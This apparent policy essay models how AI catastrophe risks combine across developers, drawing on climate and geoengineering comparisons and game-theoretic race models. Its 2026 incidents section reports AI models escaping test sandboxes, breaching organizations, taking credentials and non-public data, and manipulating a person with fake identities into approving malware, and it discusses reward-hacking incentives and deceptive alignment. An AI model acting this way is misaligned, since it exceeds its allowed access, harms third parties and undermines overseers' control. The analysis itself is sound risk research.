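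Under the common threshold, the model that fits the weakest-link label, small actors don't matter unless one of them can go further than the leading developers. People often use the label to argue that everybody, however small, must take part in an agreement, but the model supports nearly the opposite conclusion. The danger from a large number of small actors arises instead when risks are independent, which is the model closest to a sum.

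The figure of 63% depends on the actors' risks being independent, though. Each actor's risk might instead be 0.1% because there is a 10% chance that the technology makes a catastrophe feasible, and each actor would then have a 1% chance of causing one. If a catastrophe is feasible, at least one of the thousand actors will almost certainly cause it, so the combined risk is about 10%, even though each actor's risk is still 0.1%.

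People may also learn from failures. *Safety Cases* (2024) discusses the independence formula for a company that runs many AI systems, and rejects it partly because developers may notice failed attempts and react. In the extreme case it considers, a developer withdraws all its systems after one clear attempt at a catastrophe. The same reasoning can apply across developers. Suppose the thousand actors proceed one after another, and there are 19 visible failures for every catastrophe. If everyone stopped after the first event of either kind, that event would have a one in twenty chance of being a catastrophe, so the total risk would be no more than 5%. This depends on people recognizing the warning and on all the remaining actors stopping, including those who have never heard of the actor that failed.

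### Loss of control

Frontier developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's system may well exist in another's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many AI agents will run on a few similar underlying models and so share weaknesses and ways of failing. In early nuclear weapons design, too, anyone who relied on a flawed calculation would have repeated its mistake. Polborn describes a hydrogen bomb test in which the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as the designers had calculated, because they had wrongly treated one ingredient of the fuel as almost inert.

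*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines conditions that could make safety techniques fail. Some techniques might work only up to a certain level of capability, and others might fail against deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until people can no longer stop it. If all developers relied on a technique with a capability limit, the company with the most capable system would reach that limit first, even if it was more careful than its rivals in every other way. The developer who "goes furthest" in the common-threshold model may therefore be the technical leader rather than the company with the worst reputation.

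Other failures are particular to one company. Somebody may configure a test wrongly, ignore an alarm or let a thief copy a model. Real risks of losing control therefore probably have a mixture of shared and separate causes, and the mixture can change the total risk a lot. If five developers each have a 10% risk, the total risk is 10% when all of it comes from a shared flaw and 41% when the risks are independent. If there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw and the rest of each developer's risk is separate, the total is about 27%.

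For loss of control, a common threshold seems the better starting point when the danger comes from the method itself, and independent risks when it comes from carelessness in applying the method. The choice makes much less difference to the total risk in the example with one reckless developer, where the total is 10% with a common threshold and 13.5% with independent risks. But improvements at the four careful companies reduce that total only if the risks are independent.

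### Misuse of released models

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can choose which AI model to ask. If five companies refuse such requests and a sixth releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the attacker will go to the sixth. Because attackers can choose, the lowest level of protection among developers largely determines the overall level. Protection against misuse is therefore close to a pure weakest-link good, even if the developers' technical failures are unrelated.

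Risks from different users combine more like independent risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as a risk with a single agent and a direct path from cause to harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly argues that, with AI assistance, one motivated person could do what used to take teams of experts. Each additional person with access is another chance for this to happen. If a hundred such people each posed an independent risk of 0.1%, their combined risk would be about 10%.

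A weak safeguard at one developer can therefore create many small risks elsewhere. The number of developers able to make this mistake can also grow quickly. AI Safety Fundamentals reports that a Chinese company matched the size of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 about a year after GPT-3 was announced, and roughly six developers had released models of similar size half a year later.

Developers can't always undo a release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard or cut off a user. But if a company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, people can keep running their copies whatever the company later decides. The combined risk would then keep rising as long as new people found harmful uses for the model.

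### Gradual harms

Some possible harms could occur without an uncontrolled system or criminal misuse. Grey and Segerie list mass unemployment, the concentration of power and the erosion of shared knowledge among the systemic risks of AI, and note that these can arise without any single system behaving badly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how competition might lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until human institutions no longer control the outcome.

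These harms look much more like greenhouse gas emissions. If a company with a tenth of the market automates half as many jobs, total automation falls by about 5%, as long as competitors don't take over its customers. If they do, the effect is the same as leakage under a climate treaty. A small company that ignores an agreement does limited damage, and restraint by other companies can make up for it.

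Polborn suggests that the catastrophe in his model could also stand for the sudden replacement of most traditional jobs. This seems a poor fit, because unemployment depends on how much AI all employers use, whereas the outcome in the model depends only on the most extreme developer. The model would fit better if one developer's system were so good that nearly every employer adopted it.

Even when the risks from several developers add up, catastrophe may occur only once the total passes a threshold. *Against racing to AGI* also considers a series of disruptions that weaken society until it suffers a cascading collapse. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives a more technical example, in which several research groups publish components that are harmless on their own but together make a dangerous AI system possible. It calls this accumulation "AI pollution",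 and no single team would be responsible for the result. These cases resemble the climate threshold games.

| Danger | Best starting point | Who matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control through a flaw in shared methods | Common threshold (weakest link) | The developer who goes furthest |
| Loss of control through separate mistakes | Independent risks (a sum of hazards) | Every developer, in proportion to its hazard |
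| Misuse, as developers affect it | Weakest link | The least protected capable model |
| Misuse, as users affect it | Independent risks, with some shared causes | Everyone with both access and motive |
| Job loss and erosion of institutions | Aggregate effort, perhaps with a threshold | The largest developers and users |

These dangers exist at once, so their probabilities also have to be combined. Three independent dangers of 5% each give about a 14% chance that at least one occurs. *Against racing to AGI* notes that making every frontier system follow its developer's intentions would remove only one of the dangers the world faces. It also suggests that some dangers could move in opposite directions. For example, if AI takeover turned out to be unrealistic, catastrophic misuse might become more likely.

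### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 suggest that the weakest link need not be an obscure or reckless developer. In July, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of its isolated test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A few weeks later, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations. Many people regard Anthropic as a leader in AI safety, so most lists of careful developers would probably have included it.

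Failures at different AI developers don't look fully independent. Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta reportedly involved the same outside testing firm (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). A shared supplier can be a weak link for several developers at once, and comparing the companies' own safety policies wouldn't reveal it.

A shared approach to training may be another common cause. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune, describes how Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors analyzed the July test. An agent that couldn't answer a question got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or the graders caught it cheating, so trying to cheat carried no extra penalty. Knox considers this only one likely reason for what happened. But other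 companies also train models by rewarding high scores, and a similar grading mistake could produce similar behavior in their models.

Risks also combine within each developer, because each training exercise is a separate link. Financiarul reports that companies run tens of thousands of training exercises simultaneously and rely on other AI models to help monitor them. If a company ran 20,000 exercises, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, its total risk would be about 2%. That is twice the risk of a "careful" developer in the example, even though each exercise would look extremely safe.

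Some of the behavior happened during routine work. Centrum.cz's *AI od OpenAI získala 147 tisíc řádků neveřejných dat a obešla zabezpečení*, a Czech account of OpenAI's disclosures of 15 October, describes an internal model that was given five ordinary questions to answer. It found login details in the code of a research organization's website, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and got all five answers wrong. This and three other incidents in the disclosures happened during internal training and testing, not public use of ChatGPT, so rules that apply only when a company releases a model would have come too late.

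Weak security can also let outsiders acquire a developer's technology. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to people familiar with the company, staff had warned that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information about its technology relatively easily. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. A thief who copied a frontier model would have its capabilities but not necessarily any of the original developer's safeguards, so even an otherwise careful company could create a competitor that takes few precautions if its security is poor.

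Sources give very different numbers of incidents. Inc. Russia reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November and cited at least 80 cyber incidents. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that all large developers face such risks. Financiarul, citing Fortune, reports more than 100 incidents across leading laboratories. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands. These figures can't all measure the same thing, but even the lowest is too high to treat unauthorized access as a rare accident at one badly run company.

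None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't confirm that a single failure is enough to cause one. If 100 independent incidents had each carried a 3% chance of global disaster, the chance of at least one disaster by now would have been about 95%. The actual chance per incident was therefore probably lower, although incidents with shared causes are weaker evidence of this than 100 independent ones would be.

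That estimate shouldn't be applied to future systems, which may be able to do more harm before anyone stops them. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malware. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. The company says its newer models are less likely to act this way. In the same period, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The simple formula for independent risks leaves out such reactions to warning signs, but OpenAI's decision applied to only one model and didn't bind any other developer.

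## What competition does to a weakest-link good

The optimistic prediction for weakest-link goods leaves out the lead that an AI company may gain by spending less time on safety than its rivals. Polborn adds this private advantage to his model of a shared danger level.

### A contest that can end in catastrophe

Each of n developers chooses x, how far to loosen the restrictions on its AI. The highest x sets the chance of catastrophe, r. If no catastrophe happens, the developers compete for a prize, and looser restrictions make a stronger competitor. Developer i wins with probability

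wᵢ = xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + xₙ^α)

The parameter α measures how decisive a lead is. A developer that has loosened its restrictions 10% further than its only rival wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% when α is 30.

A catastrophe costs every developer 1, winning is worth v, and losing the contest safely is worth 0. Developer i therefore expects

(1 − r) × wᵢ × vᵢ − r

A developer with v = 0.1 values the prize at a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, so it would accept at most a 1% risk of catastrophe for a 10% chance of winning. Polborn illustrates v = 0 with the physicist Arthur Compton, who first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with an atomic bomb.

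### Why everyone becomes equally reckless

A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival can relax to the rival's level without adding risk, because the rival's level already determines the risk. Relaxing raises the developer's chance of winning, so it relaxes. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same x, including those who care very little about winning.

That level depends on whether any developer would gain by loosening slightly more than the rest. Loosening by 1% more raises a developer's chance of winning by about α(n − 1)/n² percentage points. With two developers and α = 3, its chance rises from 50% to 50.75%. The value of this gain is proportional to v, so it is largest for the developer with the highest v. The expected loss is the extra risk multiplied by 1 + v/n, because in a catastrophe the developer loses 1 plus its expected share of the prize, v/n. When prizes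 are small, this loss is about the same for every developer. The developer with the highest v is therefore the first to loosen more than the rest, and a common level is stable only if that developer would not gain by doing so.

For the keenest developer's v, Polborn's condition can be written as

αv(n − 1) / (n(n + v)) ≤ survival elasticity

The survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions loosen by 1%. If a 1% loosening lowers the chance of survival from 60% to 58.8%, the elasticity is 2. Developers have more reason to hold back the more steeply further loosening raises the danger. If the risk is high but further loosening would hardly change it, they have little reason to stop.

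Full recklessness is also always an equilibrium. If the others have dropped every restriction, a developer that keeps its own can't make the world safer and only reduces its chance of winning. Polborn follows Hirshleifer in treating the best equilibrium as the natural one to expect, but the large groups in the minimum-effort experiments didn't reach theirs. If α is high enough, there is no better equilibrium, and everyone drops all restrictions even for a prize that is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

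In the model, developers can loosen restrictions without spending anything. Polborn notes that if going further required a costly investment, developers with much less interest in winning might stay behind the leaders, and a decisive contest need not end in full recklessness. This version may describe the industry better because frontier AI is expensive to build, but the developer most interested in winning would still determine the level of risk.

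### A prize worth a tenth of the loss

In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to x and the keenest developer has v = 0.1. The survival elasticity is then r/(1 − r), so the lowest stable risk satisfies

r/(1 − r) = αv(n − 1) / (n(n + v))

For two developers and α = 3, the right-hand side is 0.3 divided by 4.2, or 0.071, which gives a risk of 6.7%.

| Developers | Mildly decisive contest (α = 3) | Highly decisive contest (α = 30) |
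|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 5, by Polborn's formula | 4.5% | 32% |
| 5, checking larger jumps as well | 4.7% | 38% |

The last row is needed because the formula tests only whether a slight loosening benefits a developer. The formula is correct for two developers, but with five, a larger loosening can help a developer when a slight one doesn't. In the highly decisive contest, starting from a risk of 32%, a developer that loosens by 6% raises the risk to 34% and its own chance of winning from 20% to 59%. The risk must reach about 38% before developers no longer gain by loosening.

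A single developer takes no risk, since it gets the prize anyway. When two developers compete in the highly decisive contest, each accepts a 42% chance of losing 1 for an even chance at a prize worth 0.1. Each has an expected payoff of −0.39, compared with 0.05 if both kept the risk at zero.

In the mildly decisive contest, the risk is 1.5% if both developers value the prize at 0.02. If one of them values it at 0.1 instead, the risk rises to 6.7%, and the other loosens its restrictions just as far, even though it still values the prize at 0.02.

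### Why two rivals are the worst case

Pollution usually gets worse as more people share the damage. If ten factories on a lake suffer equally from dirty water, each bears a tenth of the damage it does, and with a hundred, each bears a hundredth. In Polborn's model, a developer loses everything in a catastrophe however many others do too, so adding developers doesn't dilute the main harm each one faces. It also makes loosening less tempting. When α is 3, a 1% loosening gains a developer 0.75 percentage points against one rival but only 0.48 against four. Polborn compares the developers to criminal gangs whose violence could provoke a government crackdown, which would hurt each gang as much with four rivals as with one.

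This result holds only if no developer values the prize more than the loss from catastrophe and the newcomers value the prize no more than the existing developers do, so it doesn't mean that new AI companies make the world safer. If one of five developers valued the prize at 0.2, the risk in the mildly decisive contest would be about 8.8%, more than with the original two. The result also depends on the common threshold, because if each developer's risk were independent, every newcomer would add a further chance of catastrophe.

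### When only the winner's safety matters

Armstrong and colleagues usually find the opposite, that more teams make the race more dangerous. In their model, published in *AI and Society* in 2016, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest c − s wins, where s is again its safety level, the chance that its AI would succeed without causing a disaster. A higher μ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

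If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, lowering s slightly raises its chance of winning by the reduction divided by μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. As n grows, each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

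Here a careless developer that loses the race does no harm, because only the first AI counts. In Polborn's model every developer deploys an AI, so a reckless one endangers everybody whether or not it wins. This difference alone is enough to reverse the effect of adding developers. If only the winner's restraint mattered in Polborn's mildly decisive example, the risk would rise from 12% with two developers to 18% with five.

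Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close race. If the leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety at s, the second team can win only by setting its own safety at least Δ lower, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader were any safer, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety enough to win, so the leader goes no higher. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's AI has a 90%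 chance of causing a disaster.

There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. More teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks. At e = ½ and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

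The finding concerns knowledge of how capable rivals are. Evidence that a rival is keeping its precautions is different, and can make it easier for a developer to keep its own.

### When the rival would deploy anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the last stage of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do all human intellectual work. Two players decide whether to deploy first. Deployment costs I, succeeds safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a ruin that costs each of them D. If the winner takes everything and a safe AGI is worth V, the payoffs are

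leader: s × V − (1 − s) × D − I

follower: −(1 − s) × D

The expected ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/s, however bad the ruin would be.

If I = 1, s = 90% and D = 100, each player would rather lead than follow once V exceeds 1.1, but the leader's own expected payoff is negative until V reaches 12.2. Tan calls the range between these values of V the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by doing so. Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper end of the range to 112 but leaves the lower end at 1.1, so the greater danger does not delay deployment.

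A developer that resisted the pressure to race and waited until deployment was worthwhile for itself, counting its own loss from ruin, would deploy when V reached 12.2. That is still too early for the two players together, because the rival would lose 100 as well, and their combined payoff is negative until V reaches 23.3.

Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. If a player thinks its own AI would be safe 90% of the time and its rival's only 85%, going first lowers its expected loss from catastrophe by 5 units. Tan calls this reduction the "saviour premium". Here it is larger than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Each player may think its own AI is the safer one, so both may have this reason to go first.

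The ruin cancels because Tan compares leading only with following. If neither player deployed, the ruin wouldn't happen, so its size would matter in a comparison that included that outcome. Tan defends the narrower comparison as a description of a race already under way, in which a player must take the rival's acceleration as given. He notes that the ruin also cancels with more than two players. Safety improves with research time in his model, but the calculation assumes that the rival would deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of success. The conclusion is therefore strongest when a rival is about to deploy, and much weaker when the rival is years behind or would also stop.

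### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include the possibility that both sides hold back. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

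(½ − x) × (A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is ¼, the left-hand side is 2. When c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. When c is 3, a country prefers the baseline if the other also chooses it, so the race becomes an assurance game (also called a coordination game, trust game or stag hunt). Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, because if one country accelerates, both bear the whole cost, and the other gains nothing by holding back.

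Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many rounds, in which countries earn some income from AI before AGI arrives. Countries can then still hold back even when c is 1. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round and each country commits to one pace, both will keep to the baseline if doing so earns at least 0.25 more per round than breaking away.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, makes a stronger case for the assurance game. If both sides pause, nobody builds a superintelligence, and both get zero. A side that builds alone wins W with probability 1 − q and suffers doom, with a loss of D, with probability q. Breaking a mutual pause is a mistake if q is more than

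W/(W + D)

The tipping point is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this calculation, because nobody loses while both pause. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, someone always builds AGI, even at the baseline pace, so the fear of coming second gives each country a reason to accelerate. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an agreement could prevent the dangerous system from being built or only make the race to build it slower and safer.

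The post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom. In a comment, its author notes that if a loser's AI can cause it too, pausing may be the only equilibrium when the risk is high. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, and each side's AI has a 30% chance of causing doom. If the rival builds and only the winner's AI matters, joining the race has an expected payoff of −2.7 and staying out has one of −3.4. If both AIs can cause doom and their risks are independent, joining gives −4.6 because the second AI adds its own risk, so it is better to stay out.

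Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, allow for one state being ahead. A state can pause to make its AI fully safe or race with a 15% chance of losing control. The cost of losing control, C, is measured against a safe win worth 1. If two equal states compete for a winner-takes-all prize and are fairly sure what it takes to build a superintelligence, their formulas give:

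| Cost of losing control, C | Outcome for two equal states |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Assurance game |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever the other does |

If coming second still brought 30% of the prize, the assurance game would begin at 0.8 instead of 1.6. A state with a large lead, such as a 95% chance of winning an even race, will pause whatever its rival does. The laggard can raise its chances from 5% to 19% by racing while the leader pauses, and will do so unless C is at least 3.9, so the weaker competitor can be the one that most needs persuading.

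Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make the race more like an assurance game. Their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls, declarations and new safety institutes. It shows growing concern, but not how much of a lead any government would give up.

### Bearing the risk and keeping the prize

A common reply to all these models is that developers already have a reason to be careful, because the people who run AI companies would die in a global catastrophe like everyone else. In Polborn's example, this lowers the risk a lot. When two developers in the mildly decisive contest bear the whole loss, the risk is 6.7%. If they bore only a tenth of the loss, the prize would be worth as much to them as that share, and the risk would be 33%. Some risk remains even when they bear the whole loss, because each developer weighs only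 the danger it adds to what its rival has already created and ignores what the rival would lose.

Developers may also disagree with their critics about how large the risk is. A company that puts it at one in ten thousand may want to go ahead even if all its rivals would stop. That isn't a failure of cooperation, and an agreement that only assured the company that its rivals would stop wouldn't change its decision.

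Another reply is that a developer wins nothing if it loses control of its AI. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) first describes AGI as a permanent prisoner's dilemma, arguing that climate cooperation gets easier as damage accumulates and countries interact repeatedly, whereas the first to build AGI may win for good. This seems too optimistic about the climate, where repeated interaction hasn't ended free riding. The post then presents this reply as the strongest objection to its own argument. If racing makes a developer likely to lose control, the prize for defecting may be worth little, and the race becomes more like an assurance game. That shift depends on whether the competitors believe racing is this risky.

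The developers in Polborn's model already collect the prize only if no catastrophe happens, and they still take large risks. Needing to keep control restrains them only if a little more recklessness makes losing control noticeably more likely. In the highly decisive contest, if the danger level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200, two developers go as far as 83 and run a 41.7% risk of catastrophe. If they know the danger level is between 90 and 110, they can both stop at 90 and run no risk. As in the climate experiments, knowing more precisely where the danger begins can restrain people more than knowing that the catastrophe would be terrible.

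## When one strong contributor can protect everyone

Restraint works only if rivals also hold back, but other contributions can succeed without their cooperation. One laboratory can invent a cheaper source of clean energy or a better way to control AI, and the rest of the world can copy it. Both climate mitigation and AI safety therefore have a best-shot element. A country or company may even supply such an invention alone if its own benefit is large enough. Blomquist and colleagues call such contributors a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson.

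### Clean technology

According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, to 4.4 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Lithium-ion battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and about $115 in 2024. Countries that had done nothing to bring these prices down could still buy at the lower prices.

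Cheaper technology can lead a country to cut emissions without a treaty. Suppose an invention cuts the extra cost of clean power from $20 to $2 for each tonne of emissions avoided. In the earlier example, avoiding a tonne was worth $2.50 to a country with a tenth of the world economy, so that country now switches on its own. A country with a hundredth of the world economy gains only 25 cents per tonne, so it still doesn't switch. Once clean power costs less than coal, both countries gain by switching, and free riding is no longer a reason to delay.

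Solar power, though, came from several countries' efforts rather than a single best shot. American researchers built the first practical silicon cell in 1954, German subsidies paid for many of the early installations, and Chinese manufacturers then produced panels on a huge scale. Historically, the price of panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to 11% of its starting level. Production in any country adds to the total, so this part of the process is closer to a sum of contributions, although a few large countries made most of the panels.

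Low prices also leave some emissions untouched. An existing coal plant's construction costs have already been paid, so a new solar plant has to compete with little more than the cost of the coal plant's fuel. Cement, steel and long-distance flights still lack clean substitutes that are cheaper everywhere. A country that wants to cut emissions from these has to pay extra, and the free-rider problem remains.

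### Solar geoengineering and the free driver

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-studied method is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide there and cooled the world by about 0.5°C over the next two years. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) notes that a planetary-scale program could start to lower the average temperature within months, but its effects on regional rainfall are uncertain.

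In *The Geoengineering Put*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) cite engineering estimates that delivering the particles would cost a few billion dollars a year in an early program and $10 to $20 billion a year at full scale. They put the cost of addressing climate change by conventional means at around $1 trillion a year, at least fifty times as much.

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, describes a danger opposite to free riding. If cooling costs almost nothing, any country that wants more of it can add more, and everyone has to live with the result. The country that wants the most cooling is the "free driver", and it sets the level for the world:

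y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of cooling that country i wants and y is the amount everyone gets. A country loses λ for each unit of cooling above the level it wants and 1 − λ for each unit below it, whereas with an ordinary best-shot good, more is better for everybody. Weitzman suggests setting λ at ¾, which makes too much cooling three times as bad as too little.

Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5°C of cooling:

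| Cooling | Combined loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.675 |
| 0.2°C (the optimum) | 0.625 |
| 0.4°C | 0.775 |
| 1.5°C (the free driver's choice) | 3.6 |

In this example, the free driver leaves the group much worse off than if nobody had tried geoengineering. But if most of the others also wanted nearly 1.5°C, the free driver would benefit them.

Weitzman proposes replacing unilateral action with a vote. An increase in cooling would need three-quarters of the votes, weighted by population, and a decrease would need only a quarter. Four of the five countries prefer 0.2°C to nothing, so that proposal passes with 80%. Only three prefer 0.4°C to 0.2°C, so the increase to 0.4°C fails. He proves that, if his loss formula is right, such a vote always selects the level of cooling with the smallest combined loss. The countries also avoid a major obstacle to climate treaties because they have no large bill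 to divide.

But the country that wants 1.5°C would have to accept the result, and Weitzman concedes that his proposal is almost surely naive. Hartzmark and Shue doubt that sanctions would deter a government facing millions of deaths from heat or flooding. Preventing excessive cooling is therefore a weakest-link good, in which each country contributes by holding back and the outcome depends on the one that holds back least. The same is true of AI developers who share a common danger threshold.

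### Whether one country could really set the thermostat

Weitzman assumes that other countries can't easily reverse the cooling, but *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) argues that a country could cancel it within five years by deliberately leaking methane from its natural gas production. The temperature would return to where it began, but keeping it there would then depend on both sulfur and methane.

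*Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) models such a conflict between two nations. Each nation's loss is

(y* − y)² + z(g₁² + g₂²)

where y* is the temperature it wants, y is the actual temperature, g₁ and g₂ are the two nations' interventions, and z measures how risky geoengineering seems. Suppose one nation wants 1°C of cooling, the other wants none, z is ½, and the interventions add up. In equilibrium the first cools the world by 1.2°C and the second warms it by 0.8°C, for a net cooling of 0.4°C. Their losses are 1.4 and 1.2, compared with 1 and 0 if neither had intervened. If countermeasures are available, then, the free driver doesn't get its way, but the struggle can leave everyone worse off, including the nation that started it.

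The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the planet's temperature. This view is credible because the low estimates cover only the delivery of particles, and a country acting alone would have to keep its aircraft flying for decades while more powerful countries objected. Private efforts have been tiny so far. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* reports that the company Make Sunsets has released 213 balloons of sulfur dioxide, too little to have a measurable effect, and that another company, Stardust Solutions, has raised $60 million. No global agreement covers such projects, and Lazard notes that two proposed resolutions at the UN Environment Assembly failed.

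Even a welcome free driver would have to keep contributing. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. If the program suddenly stopped, the warming it had masked would return quickly, which is known as termination shock. Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5% chance of this each year, or 22% over fifty years. In their main calculation, geoengineering still raises welfare, but the result can reverse if termination is much more likely and does great damage even at moderate carbon levels.

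They also find that one best shot can weaken another. Geoengineering lowers the carbon price that makes clean inventions profitable, so inventors have less reason to work on them. Removing carbon dioxide from the air would eventually make it safe to stop geoengineering, but in the main calculation, once geoengineering begins, it holds back research on removal until the carbon dioxide concentration reaches 706 parts per million, compared with 427 today.

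### Finding a safety method and using it

An AI safety method developed by one laboratory can also spread to everyone else, but unlike a cheap solar panel, it may not save its adopters money. In early 2025, Anthropic published one such method, constitutional classifiers. Developers write down what content a model may and may not provide, use AI to generate examples, and train separate filters on them. The filters check users' requests and the model's answers. In Anthropic's automated tests, attempts to get around the model's safeguards succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters raised the cost of running the model by about 24%.

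Anthropic introduced filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Two months later, OpenAI described a similar two-stage monitor for biological questions in its ChatGPT agent, although the similarity doesn't prove that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic. Outsiders don't reliably know how many other developers use such filters, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out.

Discovery and use therefore follow different rules. Let dᵢ be the quality of the best method that laboratory i finds, and uᵢ the extent to which developer i uses the best method available. If the least protected developer determines the danger, then

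protection = max(dᵢ) × min(uᵢ)

A brilliant discovery multiplied by a single refusal gives zero. When the risks are independent, partial adoption does some good. In the earlier example of four careful developers with a 1% risk each and a reckless one with a 10% risk, suppose a new method removes nine-tenths of the risk for any developer that uses it:

| Who uses the method | Total risk if risks are independent | Total risk with a common threshold |
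|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.5% | 10% |
| The four careful developers | 10.4% | 10% |
| Only the reckless developer | 4.9% | 1% |
| All five | 1.4% | 1% |

The developers most likely to adopt a method voluntarily are probably the ones whose adoption matters least. Funders can therefore give research money to the most promising laboratory, but the benefit of that research depends on a separate effort to get the least willing developer to use the method.

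### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Some safety methods spread without such effort because they improve the product. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. A chatbot that follows instructions better is safer in some ways, and customers will pay more for it.

Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, then trained it again to be less harmful. When a tester played the part of an anti-AI radical, the version from before the second training suggested assassinating leading people in the field. Every company has a commercial reason to make its model helpful, but the reasons to make it less harmful are weaker, particularly for a company that expects others to suffer most of the harm.

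Blomquist and colleagues call the overlap the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for understanding what happens inside a model, for example, can help people both supervise it and build a more powerful one. The paper lists tests, incident plans, access controls and shutdown mechanisms among the work that developers can separate fairly easily from capabilities. Alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems are harder to separate.

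A government may therefore keep a safety discovery secret for fear of helping a rival's AI program. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could pass on the main principles without sensitive details, or that AI-developing countries outside the main rivalries could take the lead. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing risk, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. Restricted sharing seems sensible for findings that would greatly speed up AI development. But a reckless developer is unlikely to be a trusted recipient, and under a weakest-link rule it needs the method most.

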